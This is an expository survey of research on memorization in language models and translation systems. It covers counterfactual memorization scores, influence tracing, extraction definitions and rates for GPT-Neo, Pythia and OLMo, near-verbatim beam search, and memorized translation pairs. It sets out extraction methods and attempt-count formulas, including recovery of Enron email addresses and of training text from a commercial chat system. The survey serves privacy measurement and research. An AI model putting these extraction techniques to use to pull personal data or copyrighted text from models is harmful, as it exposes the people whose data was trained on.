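| 0.020 | Wiki-40B | One-sentence article on Longdale, Virginia |
| 0.012 | C4 | Placeholder page for a former school pupil |
| −0.003 | C4 | Advertisement for shower pans in a small Wisconsin town |

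A slightly negative score is noise around zero. The highest-scoring documents contain few secrets. The 1937 report is ordinary news, and its score is probably high because a model trained mostly on lower-case text predicts capitals badly unless it has seen the passage. Documents that rank high by counterfactual score are therefore unusual for the dataset, but not necessarily sensitive.

Grouping the scores by website shows the same pattern. In C4, pages from Chinese Wikipedia and an Australian car dealer's listings had high scores, while a site with a near-identical page for every US postal code had very low ones.

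Some documents scored low for the opposite reason, because even the IN models failed to learn them. Zhang and colleagues compared each score with the sum of the IN and OUT accuracies, which they call simplicity, and found the highest scores at intermediate values. This is partly because two accuracies that add up to s can't differ by more than the smaller of s and 2 − s. Only a document with a sum near 1 can therefore have a score near 1.

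An average over a whole document can also hide an important detail. The Wikipedia article on the German submarine U-295 scored 0.012. Most of it is technical data worded like that in other submarine articles, but it also reports that the boat damaged a British frigate on a particular day in 1944. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token article are unique to it, and the IN models predict all ten correctly while the OUT models predict none, those tokens add only 0.01 to the score. A phone number on a page of standard text could be missed in the same way. Scoring the sensitive tokens separately avoids this problem.

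### Near-duplicates and repeated passes over the data

To compare scores with duplication, Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates, which they defined as pairs of documents with an edit similarity above 0.7. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. It was negative because OUT models usually train on some other copy.

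This is a moderate correlation within about 2% of the collection, so duplication explains only some of the differences in score. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the C4 experiment on a version with near-duplicates removed, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. The clean-up had removed only about 3% of the documents and had missed many templated pages, including placeholder pages for former pupils that differed only in the names of the person and school. The high-scoring documents were mostly unaffected, as expected for text with no near-duplicates.

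Memorization grew throughout training. Scores rose consistently across all measured epochs for about 59% of RealNews documents, and no document's score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. Scores stayed at or below 0.1 for only 0.5% of documents and at or below 0.2 for 85%, so most peaked between 0.1 and 0.2. A growing minority rose well above 0.2.

Some of this growth may come from the OUT models getting worse. Ghosh and colleagues note that a model's loss on a left-out text first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it memorizes other texts. They propose comparing the IN model's loss with the lowest loss the OUT model reached at any epoch. This stricter score can never be higher than the counterfactual one, and it was lower in their experiments with the language model Mistral-7B.

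The objection applies to scores taken at epoch 60 in models that began to overfit around epoch 5. These scores combine the improvement in the IN models with the deterioration in the OUT models. They still correctly measure the counterfactual effect, since leaving the document out would produce the weaker model, but they overstate how much a good prediction depends on memory of that document.

### Tracing a prediction to one training document

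The same models can show how one document affects predictions on another. The counterfactual influence of a training document x on a text x′ is

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x′), where S does not contain x].

The only change from the memorization formula is that the models are scored on x′ instead of x. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls this quantity cross-influence.

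Zhang and colleagues estimated the influence of every training document on every validation document without training more models. Most validation documents received almost no influence from any single training document, because the models predict them from patterns that many documents share. For a few, one or several training documents had a much larger effect, and the method identifies these as the source of the information. The first four rows below are such pairs from RealNews, and the last two involve text from another model.

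| Training document | Text it influenced | Influence | Training document's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a cave excavation in Israel | The same page under a second address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Agency report on a book by Benedict XVI | Nearly identical report on another site | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Report on a preseason ice hockey game | Reworded report on the same game | 0.067 | 0.144 |
| Detailed report on a recall of turkey meat | Shorter report on the same recall | 0.036 | 0.209 |
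| Azerbaijani exchange rates for 15 March | Model-written list of rates for 15 April | 0.181 | 0.353 |
| Forecast of the Indian monsoon | Model-written forecast of the monsoon | 0.022 | 0.156 |

The strongest pairs are copies, and weaker ones describe the same event or share a stock phrase. Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable connection between the documents in pairs with an influence below 0.02. Noise would produce a threshold of about this size, because the search picks the largest of some two million estimates for each validation document. The largest of that many random errors is typically about five standard errors, or about 0.018 with the standard error of 0.0035 assumed above.

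Training documents with a large influence generally had high memorization scores. But a high score didn't guarantee influence, and the largest influences dropped sharply for training documents that scored above 0.4. Many of those were low-quality text with nothing useful for predicting other documents. Others may have contained useful details that matched nothing in the much smaller validation set. Feldman's argument that memorizing rare examples improves accuracy therefore seems to apply mainly to documents with mid-range scores here. However, the pairs consist largely of copied text, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on genuinely new documents.

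The model-written texts came from Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained on all of RealNews. Zhang and colleagues analysed 24,576 published outputs and found that the maximum influences were about half as large as those for validation documents. They suggest that the sample was too small to include matches for many memorized documents, and that some sources lay outside the 2.1 million documents they studied.

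The evidence for Grover is also indirect. The influence of 0.181 means the March exchange rates helped the 112-million-parameter models predict the April list. Grover may have learned the format from any of the similar lists in its larger training set. Tracing its output to one document would require versions of Grover trained without that document.

### From small models to large ones

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models and training sets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-3 and its successors, and that they studied mainly English. They expect larger models to show strong influence between documents that share facts but no wording. They suggest comparing versions of the same Wikipedia article written far apart in time as one test.

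The number of passes over the data is probably an even more important difference, since large models often train for a single epoch. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of further epochs in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, a project with more than 4,000 models. They used membership inference, which also compares IN and OUT models, and scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a model with 140 million parameters, the score rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. Models trained for only one epoch, with a different learning rate, scored about 0.68, so the fairer comparison is between 0.68 and 0.80. Either way, scores after 60 epochs are likely to be well above those after one.

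Model size may work in the other direction. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) tracked memorization in the Pythia models during their first pass over the data, without retraining them. The model with 70 million parameters showed no lasting memorization, while larger models memorized more and for longer. Results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those of the 12-billion-parameter model well, but results from the models with 70 and 160 million parameters predicted them less reliably, possibly because those models' training was unstable. Zhang and colleagues' models, with 112 million parameters, fall between those two sizes.

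The score also averages over training runs, so it doesn't describe any one model, and more computing power would not change this. A released model was trained on its documents in one particular order, and Lesci and colleagues found that text from the end of the first pass was the most strongly memorized when that pass ended. An average over many random orders hides such differences, so finding out what a released model contains requires testing that model.

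Tests of whether a text was in the training data and tests of whether it can be extracted can give quite different results. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most strongly identified as training data for one model, of which 713 were. They measured how likely the model was, given the first 50 tokens of each text, to produce the next 50. For the most extractable of the 713, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting those tokens.

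## Prompting language models to reproduce their training text

An extraction test needs only one trained model. Researchers have redefined it several times since 2020, mainly by changing which prompts are allowed and what counts as a match. These choices determine whether the test requires the training data, and they can change the measured rate severalfold.

### Definitions with and without the training data

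In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues call a string s of N tokens extractable from a model f if there is a prefix c for which

s = arg max f(s′ | c).

Here s′ ranges over all strings of N tokens, and f(s′ | c) is the probability of s′ after c. Searching all these strings for the most probable one is infeasible when N is large, so experimenters use greedy decoding or another standard way of generating text instead.

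The study also counts how many training documents contain the string. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it is extractable and occurs in at most k documents. A private phone number that occurs in one document is more worrying than a software licence that occurs in thousands.

The definition allows any prefix, so a prompt that asks the model to repeat a sentence makes that sentence extractable even if the model never trained on it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by using only short prefixes.

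OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the researchers looked for memorized text without access to it. They generated text in three ways and ranked the outputs by six measures, looking for text to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability compared with a reference such as another language model. They then took 100 outputs from each of the 18 combinations and checked them with OpenAI's help. In the best combination, 67% were copies of training text. The roughly 600 confirmed examples proved that extraction was possible but gave almost no idea of how much of the 40-gigabyte training set the model had memorized.

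Carlini and colleagues used the training data to measure a rate of extraction in their later study of the GPT-Neo models. They call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s from p under greedy decoding. With this definition, an experimenter can test a random sample of training text and report the percentage that is extractable.

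Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave the two approaches separate names. A string is discoverably memorized if the model completes it when prompted with its true prefix, and extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

| Version | Allowed prompts | Role of the training data |
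|---|---|---|
| Extractable, GPT-2 study | Any short prefix | Confirms that an output is a copy |
| Extractable with k tokens of context, or discoverable | The tokens that precede the string in training | Supplies the prompt and the correct answer |
| Extractable, in the 2023 sense | Anything an outsider can write | Confirms that an output is a copy |

### The GPT-Neo study

GPT-Neo is a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the study is still the most systematic account of what makes text extractable.

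Carlini and colleagues used two kinds of sample. A uniform random sample of 50,000 sequences gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but it contains almost no heavily duplicated text, so they built a weighted sample for the main experiments. At each of several sequence lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 sequences from each band of repetition counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861 occurrences in the Pile. This came to about 50,000 sequences per length and 500,000 in total.

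The prompt was the whole sequence except its last 50 tokens, and the model had to produce those 50 tokens exactly under greedy decoding. Fifty tokens of the Pile average 127 characters, or about 25 words.

The extractable share grew log-linearly with three quantities, which means that multiplying any of them by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed number of percentage points:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points, so doubling the size added about 6.
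- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced sequences that occur only a few times, and the share rose steeply for sequences that occur hundreds of times.
- **Context.** The largest model completed 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* points out that lengthening the prefix raises the extraction rate only if there is more memorization to uncover. An experimenter therefore cannot extract arbitrary text just by using a longer prefix.

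Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could have explained the effect of size. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The GPT-2 rate also did not increase with model size. Most of what GPT-2 completed was number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so better prediction accounts for only a small part of the GPT-Neo result.

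The weighted sample contains far more duplicated text than the Pile does, so its percentages are not shares of the Pile. In a uniform sample, the 6-billion-parameter model completed about 7% of 1,000-token sequences, the smallest GPT-Neo model 4% and GPT-2 2%. From results like these, Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile can be extracted from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

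"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" also tests model families other than GPT-Neo. Larger models memorized more in these families too, but the rates varied widely. T5, which learns to fill in deleted tokens, restored all the missing tokens in only 3.5% of sequences that occur 100 times, whereas a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, whose training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, completed a smaller share of Pile text than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

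Removing duplicates before training also cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% for text with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It made no difference for text with more than about 100 copies, probably because the clean-up had missed many near-duplicates.

### From one output to a probability

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so the test can only succeed or fail. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this can mislead. They prompted Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, with the first 50 tokens of a training text. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the next 36 tokens, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a wrong token and diverged from the text, although the model ranked every remaining token of the true suffix first. With sampling, the same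 model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

An experimenter doesn't have to sample to find this probability. The steps are:

1. Feed the prefix and the true suffix into the model together. In one forward pass, meaning one calculation through the network, the model outputs a probability distribution for the next token at every position.
2. Adjust each distribution to the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
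3. Read off the probability of each token that actually comes next in the suffix, and multiply these probabilities together.

The product is the generation probability, p_z. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce its suffix at least once with probability p or more:

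1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

If p_z is 0.01, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs 299 attempts, because log(0.05) / log(0.99) is 298.07. A 50% chance takes 69 attempts. For the Pythia suffix with a probability of 0.162, a 95% chance takes 17 attempts. When p_z is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p_z attempts, so a text that is ten times less probable takes about ten times as many.

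Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 training texts, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones. They then applied it to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Maximum with top-k sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The extractable share has a maximum because top-k sampling can never produce a suffix that contains a token outside the 40 most probable. Reaching that maximum can take an enormous number of attempts, so it describes a worst case rather than what an ordinary user would see. With few attempts, the greedy rate can even overstate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, an attacker who wants 99.9% certainty needs more than 169 attempts per email before the extractable share reaches the greedy rate.

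The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B. When Hayes and colleagues allowed both models the same number of attempts and required the same chance of success, GPT-Neo always had the higher extraction rate.

### Copies with small differences

Exact matching also excludes copies that differ from the original in ways a reader would hardly notice. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Under greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B continues the passage correctly except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the exact-match test counts the output as a failure.

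A near-verbatim test accepts any output within a set distance of the true suffix. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The test is easy to run with greedy decoding, because there is only one output to compare. The probability of a near-verbatim output is much harder to compute, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions.

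Sampling is the obvious alternative, but it is slow. If the near-verbatim probability is 0.01, it takes about 300 samples just to be likely to see one match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, put the number needed for a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 at about 100,000 per text. They propose a search that concentrates on the most probable outputs:

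1. Start from the prefix and find the 40 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities rescaled as in top-k sampling.
2. Extend every partial continuation by each of its 40 candidate tokens, and multiply its probability by that of the new token.
3. Keep the 20 most probable continuations and drop the rest. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates (20 × 40) at the last step.
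4. Discard the continuations that differ from the true suffix by more than five token edits, and add up the probabilities of the others.

The sum is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability because the probability of each continuation in it is known exactly, and any continuations the search missed could only add to the total. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, while the near-verbatim probability is at least 0.716.

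The search works for memorized text because the model ranks that text near the top at almost every step. A 50-token continuation with a total probability of 0.001 has an average probability per token (the geometric mean) of about 0.87, so it is unlikely to drop out of the best 20. A refined version of the search also discards any partial continuation that can no longer end within the permitted distance, which leaves room for better candidates.

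Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training set. For the probabilistic tests, they counted a sequence as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001.

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The model and the text are the same in all four cells, yet the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. Looser standards alone don't seem to explain the extra matches, because the rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

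For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the near-verbatim test added 1,606 sequences that the exact probabilistic test had missed. In 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero, so top-k sampling could never have produced it. Typical differences were as small as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on several editions of the book.

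### Rates for recent open models

Measuring discoverable extraction requires the training data, so the clearest recent figures come from models whose training data is public. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on a sample of 5,000 Wikipedia passages. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.74% of the 50-token suffixes. It reproduced only one suffix from 5,000 similar passages dated after the training cutoff, and that passage turned out not to be new text.

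In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) applied one test to 20 open models from six families. They found that OLMo 3 reproduced training text at a lower rate than its predecessor, OLMo 2, at the same size. They attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training set, but the two families differ in other ways too.

Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding with 32-token prefixes and 32-token suffixes, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those for 50-token suffixes. Within each family, the rate again rose almost log-linearly with model size. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, a code model, had the highest rate, reproducing nearly 10% of its sequences, and the first OLMo models had the lowest. Code and other highly structured text generally made up a large part of what the models memorized,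 but the share of ordinary prose tended to be higher in larger models. In Pythia, for instance, prose made up 5.5% of the memorized sequences at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion.

A rate measured with training prefixes is a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts lead to copying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two kinds of prompt on OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models. The training prefixes were the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from each training collection, and the ordinary prompts were sentences that do not occur in the training data. They sampled ten outputs per prompt and searched the whole training collection for each output. With the ordinary prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in the training collection, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% with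 the training prefixes. But when the models generated text with no prompt at all, they usually reproduced about as much training text as with training prefixes, or more. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

Commercial chat systems can also reproduce training text. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand training examples from one that had appeared to reproduce almost none.

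### Models that fill in blanks

All these definitions assume that a model generates text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens, which are blanks, and fills them in over several steps in a flexible order. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of Hayes and colleagues to such models. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable under a given mask if, with probability p or more, at least one of n attempts restores every masked token exactly. This is the same as the original definition when the mask covers only the suffix and the model fills it in one token at a time from left to right.

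The generation probability is harder to calculate here because it depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks. One forward pass is no longer enough, so Luo and colleagues average over many random mask patterns. For 200 training texts, averages over 1,024 patterns agreed well with the success rates from 100,000 generated outputs.

Exact recovery also depends on the number of steps. A model that fills ten blanks in one step predicts each token without the other nine as context. If it fills them one by one, each correct token becomes context for the next. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed filling order, splitting the steps more finely can't lower the probability of an exact copy. They assume that additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. In their experiments, exact recovery became more frequent as the number of steps increased.

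One study trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and then for one epoch on the Enron emails. For each of 3,000 email addresses, it gave both models the 100 tokens before the address, then counted the addresses that had at least a 50% chance of being recovered within 10,000 attempts. The left-to-right model met this threshold for 213 addresses. The diffusion model met it for 16 when it filled in one token at a time and for none when it filled in all of them at once.

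The number of steps therefore can't explain most of the gap. Luo and colleagues suggest that training with random masks gives a diffusion model less practice at continuing long unbroken passages. The test also suits the left-to-right model, which learned to continue text in just this way. A prompt with text on both sides of the address might recover more from the diffusion model.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

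A model that fails to reproduce a text from one prompt might reproduce it from another. Nasr and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 6B with 16,647 sequences from the Pile. For each sequence, they compared prompting the model with the true prefix to a search that used no training data. For the search, they prompted the model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens, and looked in the output for passages of at least 50 tokens that also occur in the Pile.

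| | Reproduced from its true prefix | Not reproduced from its true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Found with random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found with random prompts | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The random prompts missed 64% of the sequences that the model could complete from their true prefixes. The true prefixes also missed 26% of the sequences that the random prompts had found, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused most of these misses. They describe discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker can extract, but the sequences missed by the true prefixes show that the bound isn't strict.

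Text placed before the prefix can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 passages of web text to measure the generation probability of a 32-token suffix with and without an unrelated or loosely related document before the prefix. They tested versions of Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The added document more often pushed a suffix below their threshold than above it, but in every model some suffixes passed only with the document present, so a test that uses the prefix alone would miss them.

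Adding a document before the prefix probably has little practical effect. Satvaty and colleagues set the threshold at a log-probability of −16, or about one success in 9 million attempts, and nearly all the changes involved suffixes close to that threshold. Strongly memorized suffixes stayed above it whatever came before the prefix, and the added document mattered less as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens.

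The decoding rule and the match criterion cause further misses. In the GPT-Neo study, Carlini and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with a beam search that kept 100 candidates, which raised the extractable share by just under 2 percentage points on average and at most 5.6. Changing the match criterion had a larger effect. For sequences that occur 100 times, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the Pile. A common opening can have several continuations in the training data, and a test that checks for only one of them counts the others as failures.

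Stopping a search too early can also make the wrong model appear to reproduce more training text. Nasr and colleagues at first found more distinct training text in the outputs of Pythia 1.4B than in those of GPT-Neo 6B. As they generated more, Pythia's outputs became more repetitive, and GPT-Neo's total overtook Pythia's.

Some suffixes are too improbable to extract by repeated sampling. A suffix with a generation probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a low probability can still be evidence of memorization if the model assigns even lower probabilities to comparable text from outside the training data.

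In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose two requirements for counting a text as extractably memorized. The text must pass their comparison with matched non-training text, and a fixed procedure must be almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. A text that passes only the comparison is memorized but not extractable. If a text fails the comparison, the test supports no conclusion, because the model may have memorized it in a way that the prompt and decoding rule do not reveal.

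## Machine translation, where both tests have been applied

A translation system has far less freedom than a language model continuing a news article, because the source sentence determines most of the output. A good system therefore often produces the exact translation in its training data (the reference) just by translating well. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested an English–German system trained on 48 million sentence pairs. It reproduced 12.75% of the references word for word. Fewer than 1% of those also passed a stricter extraction test, in which the system sees only part of the source sentence.

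The counterfactual test needs little change for translation, because the OUT models show how well a system translates a sentence when that sentence and its reference translation were left out of training. Researchers first used it to study hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to their source.

### Memorized pairs and hallucinations

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that a small change to a source sentence is most likely to cause a hallucination if the system has memorized the sentence and its translation. They drew ten random subsets of about 101,000 pairs from a set of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and trained a 42-million-parameter model on each. They used the same subset estimator as Feldman and Zhang, but measured performance by the overlap between a model's translation and the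 reference translation.

With ten models, a pair has fewer than four OUT models on average. The researchers dropped pairs with fewer than two, which should be about 7% of the total.

They compared the 100 pairs with the highest scores to 100 random pairs from the rest. For each pair, they translated the source sentence again 30 times, each time with a different common word in front. They counted a new translation as a hallucination only if it had almost no overlap with the original translation and the original had some overlap with the reference. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs in each group led to at least one hallucination.

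| Overlap measure used for the scores | Most memorized pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 51 | 1 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 4 |

Exact match is a coarse measure with so few models, which probably explains the smaller gap in the last row.

The highest-scoring pairs were odd. One, which scored 0.94, paired the German "mjam" repeated four times with the English "gobble" repeated four times. Such sentences might be fragile because they are unusual, whether or not the system has memorized them, and a comparison with random pairs can't rule this out.

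Raunak and colleagues also studied hallucinations that occur without any change to the source. They added 21,000 wrong pairs to the training data, using each of 21 English sentences as the "translation" of 1,000 unrelated German ones. The resulting system hallucinated on 9 of 21 unseen German sentences, and 8 of its translations were exact copies of training references. But these pairs were designed to encourage copying. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) examined 44 different translations unrelated to their sources and found that only 4 were exact copies of training references.

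### Counterfactual scores for five million pairs

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, scored a million pairs for each of five translation directions, from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. They trained 40 models per direction for 100 epochs, each on a random half of the pairs. Training took about 1,200 processor-hours. Scores from two separate groups of 20 models correlated at 0.94, so the estimates are probably much more stable than estimates from ten models.

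Their measure of performance for a model f, a source x and a reference y with ℓ tokens is

M(f, x, y) = (p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_ℓ | y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁, x))^(1/ℓ),

where p is the probability that f assigns to each token. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which makes long and short sentences easier to compare. These English–Dutch pairs show how the resulting scores behave:

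| Reference translation | IN | OUT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the "little adventure" mentioned in the source | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Translates almost word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Has "life" where the source has "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Adds the word "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Long sentences, rare words and references that omit something typically scored high. References that belonged to a different sentence scored low, because even the IN models failed to learn them in 100 epochs. The ranking also depends on the performance measure. When Dankers and colleagues measured performance with BLEU on generated translations instead of token probabilities, the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the original ones.

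They then trained English–Dutch models without particular groups of pairs. Removing high-scoring pairs generally hurt translation quality most, which agrees with Feldman's long-tail theory. But high-scoring pairs were also more likely to lead to hallucinations when the researchers inserted a word into the source. This link appeared only in models that had trained on the pairs, which suggests that unusual wording alone doesn't explain the 2021 result.

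Researchers have also compared larger models trained with and without particular data, but only for whole test sets. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then continued training from saved checkpoints with translation test sets mixed into the data. Training on sources and references together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 30 points. The average effect was 2.5 times as large as in the smaller model.

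Most of this gain didn't carry over to test sets from the following year, so it was largely memorization. Training on only the sources or only the references had small and inconsistent effects. Kocyigit and colleagues used a single starting point and data order for each model size, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Extraction from part of the source

For translation, the closest equivalent of discoverable extraction would be to prompt the system with the full source sentence, but then an exact match proves nothing. Raunak and Menezes therefore require the system to produce the full reference from an incomplete source. Their algorithm needs one trained system and has four steps:

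1. Translate every source sentence under test with greedy decoding.
2. Keep the pairs for which the output matches the reference exactly.
3. For each of these, translate prefixes of the source and find the shortest one that still produces the full reference.
4. Count the pair as memorized if that prefix has at most 75% of the words in the source.

One training pair matches "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with the German "Warum in Peru studieren?", which translates only the question. The system reproduced this reference translation from the full source and from just the first four of the source's six words, a ratio of 0.67, so the pair counts as memorized. Replacing "Spanish" with "University", "Short" or "Summer" did not change the output. When "Why" was replaced with "You", the system translated the whole line, including the mention of courses.

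Raunak and Menezes applied the test to a system trained on the same 48 million English–German pairs that Dankers and Raunak later used. The test identified 520 memorized pairs among 208,242. To measure the effect on similar sentences, Raunak and Menezes replaced one source word at a time with plausible alternatives and counted how often the translation stayed the same. In the table, the prefix is the shortest opening part of the source that produces the reference translation, and the suffix is the rest of the source.

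| Occurrences in training | Pairs tested | Memorized | Rate | Same output after suffix change | Same output after prefix change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 174 | 0.17% | 43.24% | 17.58% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 317 | 0.32% | 62.84% | 11.67% |
| 3 | 5,381 | 17 | 0.32% | 49.52% | 28.42% |
| 4 | 1,885 | 5 | 0.26% | 34.00% | 27.40% |
| 5 | 976 | 7 | 0.72% | 70.00% | 26.67% |
| All | 208,242 | 520 | 0.25% | 51.65% | 16.65% |

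The sample contains as many pairs that occur twice as pairs that occur once, so its overall rate of 0.25% is not an estimate for the whole training set. If most pairs in the training set occur only once, its rate is closer to 0.17%.

Raunak and Menezes conclude that repetition increases memorization, and the memorization rate nearly doubles from one occurrence to two. The evidence for higher counts is weak because the last three groups contain only 29 memorized pairs in total. In their Russian–English system, the rate rose from 0.53% at one occurrence to 1.20% at two, then fell to 0.41% at three.

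Changing the first word of the source was especially effective, leaving the translation unchanged only 8% of the time. The researchers used this to get better translations from the same system by putting an exclamation mark in front of the source and removing it from the output. For "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", the system had reproduced a reference that left out Italy, but with the exclamation mark it translated the whole phrase.

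This method produced new translations for 339 of the 520 memorized pairs, or 65.2%. The exclamation mark was the best of five symbols tried, so this figure is somewhat inflated. The average score on an automatic measure of quality rose from 54.6 for the memorized translations to 84.0 for the new ones. The system could evidently translate many of these sentences well but had produced the memorized translations instead.

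### What the missing words control for

Cutting the source sentence short provides some of the control that retraining does, with much less compute. The system no longer has all the information it needs to translate the full sentence, so if it still produces the exact reference translation, it probably filled in the rest from something it learned in training.

However, the system may have learned the translation from other pairs. For example, the test identified the source sentence "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen" as memorized, which means the system must have produced the complete German greeting from at most the first four words, without "and gentlemen". Its training data include 1.8 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, where speakers use such greetings all the time. A system trained without this one pair would almost certainly complete the greeting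 too, so the pair's counterfactual score should be close to zero.

The resulting errors matter to users no matter which pair they come from. In October 2022, Google's public translation system gave the same German translation for "ladies and CEOs" and "ladies and doctors".

The Peru example has a different weakness. "Warum in Peru studieren?" correctly translates the first four words, so a system that had never trained on the pair could easily produce it from the prefix. The evidence of memorization is that the system also omits "Spanish Courses" when given the full source. It could have learned this omission from this pair or from similar web pages that have it too.

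A baseline would help to separate these cases. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend for language models could also work here, by running the test on pairs that the system was not trained on and counting how many pass. Raunak and Menezes ran the test only on training pairs, though they acknowledge that a threshold above 75% would produce false positives, because the system would then receive nearly the whole source.

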